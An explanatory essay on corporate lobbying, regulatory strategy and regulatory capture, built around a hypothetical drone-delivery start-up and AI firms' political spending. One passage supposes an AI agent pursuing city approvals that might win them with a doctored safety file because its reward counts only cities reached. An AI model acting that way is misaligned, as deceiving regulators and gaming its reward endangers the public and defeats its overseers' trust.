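# Lobbying and regulatory strategy in technology firms, and what they imply for AI systems asked to make a venture succeed

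## What is regulatory strategy, and where does government enter a technical venture?

Regulatory strategy is a firm's plan for dealing with the public officials who decide what it may sell, where, and on what terms. Most technical ventures eventually need one. A new medicine or self-driving taxi can work well and have buyers waiting, yet be kept off the market until a regulator approves it or a legislature repeals a law that blocks it. Firms respond by preparing applications, sending engineers to explain the technology, paying lobbyists, donating to political campaigns, suing, and sometimes hiding information.

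Regulatory strategy is part of what business schools call nonmarket strategy, a firm's plan for dealing with governments, courts, activists and the public, as distinct from customers and competitors. Baron (1995), in *The Nonmarket Strategy System*, argued that forces outside the market can shut a firm out of new markets, limit its prices and raise its costs, but can also open markets and handicap its rivals, so managers should plan for them as carefully as for competition. It is less certain whether firms gain by combining political with market activity. Hadani and Schuler (2025), in *But the Emperor has no clothes!*, studied more than 2,200 listed American firms and found no clear financial benefit.

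### Lobbying, compliance and rent-seeking

Political engagement, the broadest term, covers any act meant to change what officials, regulators, lawmakers or voters decide. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2024) contains a definition almost as broad, covering actions aimed at officials, the media or a general audience that promote the actor's interests in a public decision or an election. The OECD's member governments, mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the recommendation and called lobbying a legitimate way to take part in public decisions.

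Lobbying means communicating with officials or lawmakers to influence a decision. Tresch (2021), in *Outside Lobbying*, describes two routes. Inside lobbying approaches policymakers directly, through personal contacts with civil servants and legislators, seats on advisory boards, and evidence at hearings. Outside lobbying uses press releases, petitions, public meetings or demonstrations to show policymakers that voters care about an issue and may vote on it. Most interest groups do some of both. Scholars disagree about whether political contributions count as lobbying. Wolton's *Lobbying, inside and out* treats contributions to decision-makers as inside lobbying, while Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, define lobbying as the strategic communication of politically relevant information and treat campaign money separately. The narrower definition has the advantage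 of separating arguments from donations, which influence officials differently.

Ordinary legal compliance means doing what the rules already require, such as registering aircraft, keeping maintenance logs and reporting accidents. The firm asks nobody to make a decision. In permission-seeking, the firm applies for a licence, permit or approval, and an official decides using criteria set by the existing rules. A firm lobbies when it tries to change the rules, or to sway an official on a matter the rules leave open.

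American law draws the line slightly differently. The U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page for the Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a "lobbying contact" as a communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, a rule, a federal policy or programme, or a nomination that the Senate must confirm. Talks about a single permit or licence can qualify. The definition excludes filings required by statute, simple requests for the status of an application, testimony to Congress, and written comments in a public proceeding. Covered executive officials are mostly senior appointees, so a career safety inspector is not one.

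An engineer who answers an inspector's questions about a drone's battery is not lobbying. A chief executive who asks the agency's politically appointed head to speed up the drone's application probably is. A forty-page public comment urging the agency to rewrite its rule is not legally lobbying, even though its whole purpose is to change a decision, because the Act is meant to disclose private contacts and the comment is already public. The comment still counts when deciding whether a firm is engaged in politics.

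A firm is rent-seeking when it spends resources to win income through political favour instead of by producing something of value. Krueger (1974), in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, studied import licences in India and Turkey. Where officials allocated licences in proportion to factory capacity, an owner could profit by building capacity that would stand idle, because it qualified the factory for more licences. Krueger estimated the income available from such restrictions in India in 1964 at 7.3 percent of national income. Competition for this income included both legal activity, such as trips to the capital, and illegal activity, such as bribery. Krueger also noticed that people rarely think of themselves as rent-seekers, and that rent-seeking is usually one part of an ordinary business. Econlib, an online economics library, explains that the spending can be rational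 for the firm while being a pure loss to the economy.

Much lobbying is not rent-seeking. A firm that argues for a rule letting anyone with a safe drone fly is asking for a chance to compete, while one that argues for an exclusive licence in each city is seeking a rent. An agency that routinely grants such favours is in a state of regulatory capture, meaning that it regularly serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense.

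### A drone firm from prototype to national service

A hypothetical American start-up wants to deliver parcels by drone. It has a working prototype, a dozen engineers and a warehouse on the edge of a mid-sized city.

The start-up's dealings with government begin with testing. Under the rules for small commercial drones, a pilot or a network of observers must keep the aircraft in view throughout the flight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, a Washington think tank's analysis. Flying farther requires an individual waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The rule is easy to meet over a test field, but a firm that had to post observers along every delivery route would save little compared with using a van. The FAA also runs test programmes. Its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* page describes a pilot programme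 that ran from 2017 to 2020, and AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026) reported that the agency was opening the successor programme to up to eight new participants. Because there are so few places, the start-up has an early reason to care how officials choose participants.

Safety certification covers both the aircraft and the company. For the aircraft, the FAA publishes airworthiness criteria for a specific drone, and the maker must meet them to earn a type certificate, which approves the design. For the company, the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* page describes a five-phase air carrier certification process. According to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026), seven drone operators hold the air carrier certificate.

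Officials' discretion varies by approval, and this affects strategy. The law requires the FAA to issue an operating certificate once it finds a carrier properly equipped and able to operate safely, so the best way to get one is to be safe and to document it. Type certificates for delivery drones, however, are not yet routine. According to the FAA's *Operations of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Deliveries*, carriers have been flying under exemptions that the agency means to replace. An exemption leaves officials more room for judgement, which gives a firm more to argue about.

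The start-up must also deal with airspace and local rules. To fly beyond the pilot's sight, it needs an exemption from the ordinary right-of-way rule. The approval that finally allows deliveries, as the FAA describes it, is a set of operations specifications for a particular area, and issuing them triggers environmental review. The firm may need local government approvals too. Expanding to new areas multiplies these requirements. Gunn (2026) reported in *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities* that the retailer was taking its service to nearly 500 cities, an expansion that involves many official decisions as well as logistics.

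The FAA has proposed a general rule, Part 108, that would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight without a separate waiver each time. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its proposal in August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. As of 3 December 2026, it was still waiting for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal rules, to complete its review. The question of who must give way had been in dispute all year. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would in some circumstances have to yield to delivery drones, and the FAA reopened public comment on that point in January. Private pilots would have to buy the equipment or yield in those cases, while the provision could decide whether a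 national network is practical for the start-up.

Liability, public contracts and exports bring in other officials. Courts and state legislatures decide who pays when a drone crashes through a roof, and their decisions affect the price of insurance. If a county health service wants blood samples flown between clinics, its procurement staff write the tender, and a requirement for range or payload can suit one bidder's aircraft and rule out another's. To sell abroad, the firm may need an export licence for the drone or its sensors, and it will also have to meet the foreign aviation authority's requirements. Some start-ups decide at the outset that the law must change for their business to work, a practice known as regulatory entrepreneurship.

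### Four kinds of dealing with government

At any of these points the firm can give an official a reason to say yes, or avoid needing one, in four ways.

*Permission-seeking* means following the rules. The drone firm applies for its air carrier certificate, submits its manuals and flight records, and fixes any problems the inspectors find.

*Supplying information and argument* relies on facts and reasons. The firm files a comment on Part 108 with data from its own collision-avoidance trials and argues that crewed aircraft should carry position-broadcasting equipment. Officials often need this help. Bombardini and Trebbi point out that a member of Congress has around fifteen staff and faces thousands of legislative items in each two-year term. They also warn that a firm has a stake in the policy and may overstate the jobs it would bring to a district or play down its costs. The information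 is still useful, and an official who knows its source can allow for the slant.

*Applying pressure* works by making an official fear losing votes, money or jobs, whatever the merits of the proposal. Before a city council votes on launch sites, the drone firm sends every customer in the city a message with a button that emails their councillor, and tells councillors that it might build its next depot in the neighbouring county. Donations and allied groups can serve the same purpose. These tactics can all be truthful and legal. Pressure is hard to measure because, as Bombardini and Trebbi note, a credible threat to fund a politician's opponent may work without the firm spending anything.

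*Deception or evasion* relies on the official not knowing. The drone firm leaves two crashes out of its safety file, or flies beyond sight without a waiver and hopes nobody notices. Bombardini and Trebbi recount a real case of faked public support. Entergy, an energy company that wanted to build a power plant in New Orleans, paid $55,000 through consultants for actors who spoke at two city council meetings. This helped secure approval for the plant, and the council fined the company $5 million when the scheme came to light.

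The boundaries are not always clear. A customer message campaign is pressure if the customers are real but deception if they are invented. Corporate charity can blur the boundaries further. Bombardini and Trebbi report that grants from a company's foundation make a non-profit 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule that the company has also commented on. The non-profit may well believe what it writes, but an official who does not know about the grant will treat the two comments as independent when they may not be.

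### The instruments firms use

Most instruments can be used for more than one kind of dealing. The same trade association can submit honest data and threaten a senator with an advertising campaign. Bombardini and Trebbi describe how most of these instruments work in the United States and how much of each appears in the public record.

| Instrument | How it reaches a decision | What outsiders can see |
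|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbying | Employees or hired lobbyists take information and requests to officials and legislators | Quarterly reports on the client and the agency or chamber contacted, without the names of individual officials |
| Campaign money | Employees and shareholders fund a political action committee that gives to candidates; since 2010 firms may also pay for independent campaigning | Committee gifts are on record, but some non-profits can campaign without naming their donors |
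| Hired former officials | They know the procedures and can get a meeting | Often little: an adviser who lobbies for less than a fifth of the working time need not register |
| Charity | Grants go to causes in a useful legislator's district, or to groups that comment on rules | Company foundations must list their grants; direct company gifts can stay private |
| Trade associations | Firms share the cost of a common position | The position, though seldom which member pushed for it |
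| Lawsuits | A court can strike down a rule or order an agency to act | Most court filings |
| Public campaigns | Advertising and mobilised customers change what voters want | The campaign, but not necessarily its cost |

Firms substitute one way of influencing government for another. According to Bombardini and Trebbi, Walmart gives little to Arkansas's members of Congress because so many of their voters depend on the company that the members will listen anyway. A start-up with a dozen engineers has no such influence, and would more likely join an association or hire a former FAA employee. Its opponents have ways to influence government too. NBAA (2025), the trade association for business aviation, was surveying its members about the drone proposal within a month of its publication.

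### When an AI system does the work

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues an assigned goal over many steps by using tools, sending messages and spending money. Suppose the drone firm gives one a budget, an email account and its flight records, and tells it to have the service running in fifty cities within two years. The instruction does not mention government, but every city needs official approval, so approval becomes an instrumental goal, something the agent seeks only because it helps to reach another goal. Because the agent can write letters, buy advertising and choose which crash reports to attach, it could use all four kinds of dealing. Which ones it uses will depend in part on its training. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If the score counts only cities reached, the agent scores the same whether it wins a city's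 approval with a careful application or a doctored safety file.

Governments have begun to notice the technology, and the OECD text lists AI tools among the new channels of influence. Evidence on how AI agents behave in such work dates mostly from 2025 and 2026. Research on firms goes back much further but is mostly American. Both bear on whether an AI system told to make a technical venture succeed would have reason to engage in politics as firms do, whether it would learn to, and what could keep its work out of politics.

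## How common is political activity among technology firms, and when does success depend on it?

Most American companies never lobby the federal government in their own name, and those that do are mostly large. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2013), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, matched the accounts of 3,260 listed American firms from 1998 to 2006 with the lobbying reports required by law. Only 10 percent of the firms lobbied in any of those years. On average, the firms that lobbied had roughly four times the sales of those that did not.

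### Why firms rarely start or stop

A firm that lobbied in one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying the next, and in a typical year 96 percent of the money came from firms that had lobbied the year before. Kerr and colleagues explain this by the cost of starting and the value of experience. A newcomer must find lobbyists, teach them the business, decide what to ask for and learn which officials matter. Managers then get better with practice, and officials come to trust people they know. In a simplified form of their model, a firm lobbies in a given year if

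G + δ(V₁ − V₀) ≥ F

Here G is the extra profit that lobbying would bring this year, V₁ and V₀ are the firm's expected future value if it does or does not lobby now, δ discounts the future, and F is the cost of starting to lobby. F is zero for a firm that lobbied last year. Such a firm may keep lobbying in a year when G is small to avoid paying F again later. A newcomer with the same G may decide not to lobby.

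Some firms might lobby every year because they are large, so Kerr and colleagues controlled for size, research spending and lasting differences between firms. Having lobbied the year before still raised the chance of lobbying by 44 percentage points in one statistical model and 65 in another. The researchers also studied what happened in 2004, when a temporary increase expired and the annual cap on H-1B visas, which technology firms use to hire foreign engineers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Firms that already lobbied on other subjects shifted their efforts towards visas, but the cut did not lead other firms to start lobbying, even those that relied heavily on the programme.

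A start-up is therefore unlikely to begin lobbying alone just because a rule threatens it. A dozen engineers are more likely to lack time and contacts than money, since the median newcomer to lobbying in the study spent about $74,000 in its first year, less than an American engineer's salary. They can instead join a group that already lobbies. Trade associations made up 15 percent of the 2,000 biggest lobbying spenders, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a national business association, advertised that 96 percent of its members had 100 employees or fewer. Investors can also lobby for the companies they fund. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ranks among the ten technology companies that lobby most, and it has opposed state regulation of AI.

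The 10 percent figure understates political engagement because it leaves out associations, state and city lobbying, campaign money and very small lobbying budgets. Its data also end in 2006. It does show that only a minority of firms did registered federal lobbying, even among those large enough to be publicly traded.

AI agents could change that by lowering F. Much of F is the cost of research, such as reading rules, identifying the right officials and working out what rivals want, and an agent can do this work cheaply. Years of acquaintance with a committee's staff would be harder to replace.

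### Measuring a large firm's political footprint

Lobbying reports also miss much of the biggest companies' political activity. Bombardini and Trebbi tried to put a dollar value on several kinds of it and add them up to a total they call the firm's political footprint. They used 2015 and 2016 data for 716 companies that had been in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed firms, at some point since 2000. The table lists the components from largest to smallest.

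| Component | How the total values it |
|---|---|
| Employees' votes | $145.60 for each American employee, an earlier estimate of what a vote is worth to a politician |
| Lobbying | The amounts in federal lobbying reports |
| Charity | 14.3 percent of the company foundation's grants, the estimated political share |
| Political connections | The estimated gain in government contracts when a firm hires an agency official |
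| Campaign money | Gifts from the firm, its political action committee and its employees |

Political spending averaged about 0.05 percent of revenue. The mean was $7 million and the median just over $2.6 million, so a minority of firms spent far more than the rest. Such companies typically spend 5 to 10 percent of revenue on research and development or on marketing, 100 to 200 times as much.

However, the footprint does not measure spending. Its largest component is the value of employees' votes, so a company with 50,000 American workers scores $7.3 million for them even if it never mentions politics to them. The drone start-up's dozen engineers would add less than $2,000. The footprint also counts political connections as a benefit to the firm, although most of the other entries are costs. Bombardini and Trebbi left out anonymous political donations, advertising about public issues and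 staged grassroots campaigns because they had no usable data on them. They call the exercise a proof of concept, and it is more useful for ranking instruments than for estimating how much firms pay.

### Why firms spend so little when so much is at stake

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why political donations are so small if they buy policy. Bombardini and Trebbi give the example of the Farm Bill, which distributes billions of dollars in subsidies, while all political action committees together give a few hundred million per election cycle. An investment with such high returns should attract more money until the returns fall. Legal limits on donations do not explain why this has not happened, because many donors give less than the maximum.

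In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) concluded that political donations are too small to be an investment. They saw giving mainly as a form of participation, something people do because they care about politics or enjoy it.

Bombardini and Trebbi reply that firms often offer politicians something other than money, such as the votes of Walmart's employees in Arkansas, and that donation records leave out threats and untraceable money. Across the channels they can measure, the median political footprint is about a quarter of the median S&P 500 chief executive's pay of $9.9 million, an amount they argue nobody calls trivial.

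This only partly explains why firms spend so little. Tullock compared political spending with what firms stand to gain, so comparing the footprint with a chief executive's salary does not address his puzzle. Even with votes included, the average footprint is 0.05 percent of revenue. The cost of starting explains why many small firms spend nothing, but not why a company that already has a lobbying office does not double its budget. The remaining possibility is that an extra dollar buys much less than the average dollar appears to. Whether that is true depends on what firms gain from lobbying.

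A venture can take part in politics on a small budget, so a spending limit alone would do little to stop the person or AI agent running it from doing so.

### What AI companies spend

The largest technology companies also spend small sums on lobbying relative to their revenue. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). It had spent $5.8 million in the same quarter of 2025 (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*), about 0.01 percent of its $51 billion revenue that quarter.

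AI developers started lobbying later, and their spending is growing faster. Anthropic disclosed $1.56 million for the first quarter of 2026, a record for the company, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put OpenAI at $1 million. For the second quarter, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for the chipmaker Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. Nvidia's spending was down from $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025.

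Published lobbying totals for the third quarter of 2026 differ. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from a watchdog group, put OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, up 23 percent in three months. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from an Albanian news site, put the three at nearly $6 million. POGO's growth rate implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Stan's figures for that quarter total only $4.4 million, so POGO appears to count something extra. It may be counting payments to outside lobbying firms twice, because a company with its own lobbyists must already include those payments in its report. The lower figure is probably closer to what the companies spent. Either way, spending rose by at least a fifth in one quarter.

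Lobbying about AI extends well beyond the developers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on such spending. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they act independently of candidates, and to non-profits that don't have to name their donors. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), by Issue One, another reform group, had already counted more than $190 million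 by April for the technology industry as a whole.

AI companies have funded opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, while a rival group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million electing supporters of lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). By September Anthropic's gifts had reached $40 million, according to Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (*New York Post*, 2026). Earle also reports that Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, lost a New York Democratic primary in which groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting him and Leading the Future attacked him.

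Anthropic's $40 million is more than eleven times what it reported for lobbying in the first half of the year. Kerr and colleagues found the opposite pattern for 1998 to 2006, when total lobbying spending was about nine times campaign contributions. Most of the AI industry's political spending in 2026 did not appear in its lobbying reports.

### When one official decision settles the outcome

How much a company spends on lobbying is a poor guide to how much it depends on government. Cruise, Nvidia and Anthropic each lost, at short notice, permission to sell something important, and the consequences were very different.

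Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, needed permits from two California agencies to run taxis without drivers in San Francisco. It campaigned hard for them, buying full-page newspaper advertisements in July 2023 under the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". In August the state's Public Utilities Commission voted, over the objections of city officials, to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge fares throughout the city at all hours.

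On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It called the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, saying that Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video for officials, but a poor internet connection had interfered and they had not described the dragging aloud.

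Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business the next month, after spending more than $10 billion. It gave cost and competition as its reasons, so the suspension was not the only cause. But Waymo, which kept its permits in the same city under the same rules, went on expanding. Cruise lost its business largely because of the crash and what it told officials afterwards, even though it had won the political argument in August.

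Nvidia depends on government for access to a single foreign market, China. In April 2025 the US government told the company it would need a licence to export its H20 chip there, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July, after its chief executive met President Trump, the company said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said he would allow exports of a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25 percent of sales, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 applications case by case. When Nvidia reported its results in February, it had still earned nothing from those licences.

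Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that the company lost an estimated $50 billion in sales in China. Tullock was puzzled by this kind of gap between political spending and the money at stake. But Nvidia did not need China to survive, as its revenue exceeded $200 billion in the year to January 2026. The US government alone also could not give Nvidia access to the Chinese market, because the Chinese government had a say too.

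Anthropic's case was the fastest. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A presidential order issued that month had asked developers to give the government early access to new models voluntarily and said that it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare (2026), a publication on law and national security, reported one analysis that called the result a licensing system in practice. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company's lobbyists had met White House and Commerce Department officials that quarter to discuss subjects including export controls. The timing does not show that those meetings restored the models. A nineteen-day withdrawal did not threaten a company of Anthropic's size, but a start-up with one product and a few weeks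 of cash might not have survived it.

These cases differ in how much of the business one agency could stop and how long the company could wait. The drone start-up is closest to Cruise because it has one product, needs permission before it can fly a paid delivery, and could lose that permission overnight after an accident. Each of the three companies was already large or well funded when the decision came, so the cases do not show how often officials stop smaller ventures.

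### Companies that grew before they had lobbyists

Microsoft is the best-known counterexample. It sold software, which needed no government licence, and it had no lobbyist in Washington until 1995, twenty years after its founding, when its annual revenue was nearly $6 billion. Its business did depend on copyright protection for computer programs, but the company did not have to secure that protection itself. Congress confirmed it in 1980, following the advice of a national commission.

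Microsoft did not open a lobbying office right away when a federal antitrust investigation into the company began in 1990. In 1998 the Justice Department and twenty states sued it for abusing its monopoly. A judge ordered the company to split in two in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order the following year. By then Microsoft was lobbying heavily. It spent $58 million on lobbying from 1998 to 2006, the most of any listed firm that Kerr and colleagues studied.

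Microsoft is only one case, and companies that failed because they ignored Washington are harder to find than famous successes. Still, it shows that a technical venture can become very large without lobbying if nobody has to approve its product, and that success can attract the government's attention. Ride-hailing and home-rental companies such as Uber and Airbnb, by contrast, launched in places where local rules were an obstacle.

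Like Microsoft, the AI industry did little lobbying at first. As recently as 2022, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists, according to Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November without asking any agency for approval. Nvidia had about $27 billion in annual revenue when the government first required licences for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China in August 2022. By mid-2026 Anthropic had learned that the government could take a released model off the market, and its lobbying that spring was more than double that of a year earlier.

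## Why do regulators sometimes end up serving the firms they regulate?

An agency that can take one firm's product off the market can also keep a rival's product off it, so a firm may prefer a friendly regulator to none. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had created five years earlier to supervise the railways. He argued that the Commission could be "of great use to the railroads" because it satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising very little. He also expected it to side with the railways more as it grew older.

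### Ageing agencies and organised interests

Marver Bernstein, an American political scientist, quoted Olney's letter in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) and argued that agencies pass through a life cycle. Before an agency exists, a scandal or long-running abuse angers the public until Congress passes a law, usually a vague compromise. The young agency is eager but inexperienced, and the firms have better lawyers. Its supporters assume the law has solved the problem and turn to other causes. The mature agency has few allies, so it avoids conflict and relies on the firms for information and support in Congress. In old age it mostly protects the industry as it is, until another scandal starts the cycle again.

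Bernstein attributed capture to the public's loss of interest, but that doesn't explain why the firms stay interested. Some agencies also never go through the early period of zealous regulation he described. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly where, let in no new long-distance carriers between its creation in 1938 and 1971.

The economist Mancur Olson explained this difference in interest in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule limits drone delivery to five approved operators and costs each of 10 million households an extra $5 a year. The households lose $50 million in total, and if all of it is split evenly among the operators, each gains $10 million. Any one operator would come out ahead even if it paid for a $1 million lobbying campaign alone. But few people will spend an evening reading a draft rule to save $5, and a household that does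 nothing still benefits if others get the rule repealed, which Olson called free-riding. He thought that large groups mostly overcome it by selling members something else, such as insurance or a journal, and using the proceeds to pay for lobbying.

An industry of ten thousand small firms has the same difficulty organising as households do. Olson's argument therefore implies that concentrated industries have an advantage over scattered ones, not simply that business has an advantage over the public.

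### What industries want from the state

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, had earlier argued that regulation mostly had little effect. According to Chicago Booth, the university's business school, he abandoned that view as evidence accumulated. By 1971 he thought that regulation did a great deal, mainly for the regulated. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operated for its benefit. He listed four things an industry might seek:

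- *Money.* American airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies up to 1968, sometimes without carrying any mail.
- *Control over entry.* Licences and quotas keep out new competitors.
- *Power over related products.* Butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.
- *Price-fixing.* A ban on paying interest on current accounts spared banks from competing for deposits.

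Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because newcomers would claim a share of any cash subsidy. In his example, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but it would have had to share the money with every new refiner.

Political parties can favour an industry because voters rarely follow individual policies, while the industry will spend money and votes to replace a politician who refuses. Going through politics also has drawbacks for industries. Small firms get more than they would in a market: the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Reviews cause delays, and outsiders, such as towns that want to keep an unprofitable railway line,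 gain a say in decisions.

Stigler tested the theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. He expected states to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railway journeys were long (trucks competed mainly over short distances), and where roads were good, and the data supported all three predictions. However, a lawmaker who cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks on better roads. The link with railway journeys is better evidence, since the distance freight travels by rail has no obvious bearing on how much weight a road can carry. The clearest case was Texas and Louisiana, which limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

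Stigler's second test supported his theory less well. If organised groups obtain regulation, states should have licensed an occupation earlier where it was larger and more concentrated in cities. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, although the nine significant ones all pointed in the expected direction. A comparison between occupations gave the theory a little support. Licensed workers were less likely to work for businesses, which could organise against licensing. States with many livestock, whose owners pay for vets, licensed vets later. Stigler claimed only a "modicum" of support. A critique in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, calls his statistics crude and notes that two brief case studies cannot represent regulation in general.

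### Peltzman's compromise price

Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague, asked why a politician would give an industry everything it wanted when consumers vote too. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), he modelled a regulator who sets a price p to maximise political support M, which depends on the price and on the industry's profit π:

M = M(p, π), where π = f(p)

Support falls as the price rises, because consumers pay more, and rises with profit, because producers reward their friends. Profit is zero at the competitive price and rises with the price until it peaks at the monopoly price. The regulator does best where

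M_π × f′(p) = −M_p

The left side is the support the regulator gains from producers by raising the price slightly, which equals the extra profit, f′(p), times the support each extra dollar of profit brings, M_π. The right side is the support the regulator loses among consumers.

At the monopoly price, profit is at its peak, so a small price cut barely reduces it but pleases consumers, and the regulator lowers the price. At the competitive price, a small increase gives producers their first profits, which makes them very grateful, while consumers barely notice, so the regulator raises the price. Peltzman assumed that each side's gratitude grows more slowly as it gains more, and that its anger grows faster as it loses more. The regulator therefore settles on a price between the two.

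Suppose a city council licenses one drone delivery service. Each delivery costs the firm $2, and customers order 10 − p thousand deliveries a day at a price of p dollars. Each thousand dollars of daily profit earns the council one point of support, and consumer opposition equals the square of the gap between price and cost.

| Price | Daily profit ($ thousand) | Consumer opposition | Net support |
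|---|---|---|---|
| $2 (competitive) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $3 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| $4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| $5 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| $6 (monopoly) | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The council chooses $4, and the firm keeps three quarters of the monopoly profit. If consumers organised and their opposition doubled, the council would choose a price of about $3.33. Capture can be partial in this model, because the industry's share depends on how well each side turns its losses into political trouble.

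It also helps explain which industries governments choose to regulate. A politician gains most where regulation can change the price most. Those industries are either close to perfect competition, such as farming and trucking, where producers are grateful for a price increase, or natural monopolies, such as electricity, where consumers are grateful for a cut.

Within a few years, Congress opened the airlines (1978) and trucking (1980) to competition, which the theory could not easily explain, because most airlines, the trucking companies and the truckers' union had objected. Peltzman argued in 1989 that rules can destroy the profits they were meant to protect. Airlines that could not compete on price had competed by running more flights with emptier planes, so they had less profit left to defend. This explanation fits trucking badly, because trucking companies and their union were still doing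 well under the rules when Congress relaxed them.

The growth of health, safety and environmental regulation was even harder to explain, since polluters did not ask for it. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes a passage in which Peltzman accepts that capture theory fits trucking and occupational licensing but sees environmental regulation as the most prominent exception.

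### How an official comes to favour a firm

Stigler and Peltzman treated the state almost as a single actor. In practice, legislators delegate to agencies, which often know things that legislators do not. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988) models capture as a result of this gap in knowledge.

Suppose a county pays a firm to fly blood samples between clinics. The service costs the firm either $8 million or $10 million a year, and only the firm knows which. The county's contracts office sometimes finds proof that the cost is low, which it can hide but not forge. If it produces the proof, the county board pays $8 million. If it reports finding nothing, the board has to offer $10 million, because a high-cost firm would refuse anything less. A low-cost firm therefore gains $2 million a year if the office hides the proof, so it has reason to share some of that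 gain with the office's staff.

The board could pay the office a bonus for proof, large enough to beat the firm's offer. Or it could make the secret less valuable by paying the firm's actual costs plus a small fee, but the firm would then have less reason to save money. The published version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), concludes that the threat of capture pushes governments towards such weak incentives to cut costs, and that an interest group has more power when it gains from withholding information from Congress than when it gains from providing it.

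An official can also help a firm without hiding anything. When a subject is complicated, the agency depends on industry experts, and its decisions tend to reflect what they choose to explain. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a 2014 book on preventing capture, Moss and Carpenter cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that this can happen even when regulators sincerely pursue the public interest. The public might still be better off than if the government banned the activity or left it alone. Moss and Carpenter also describe what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does and believe that helping the industry serves the public.

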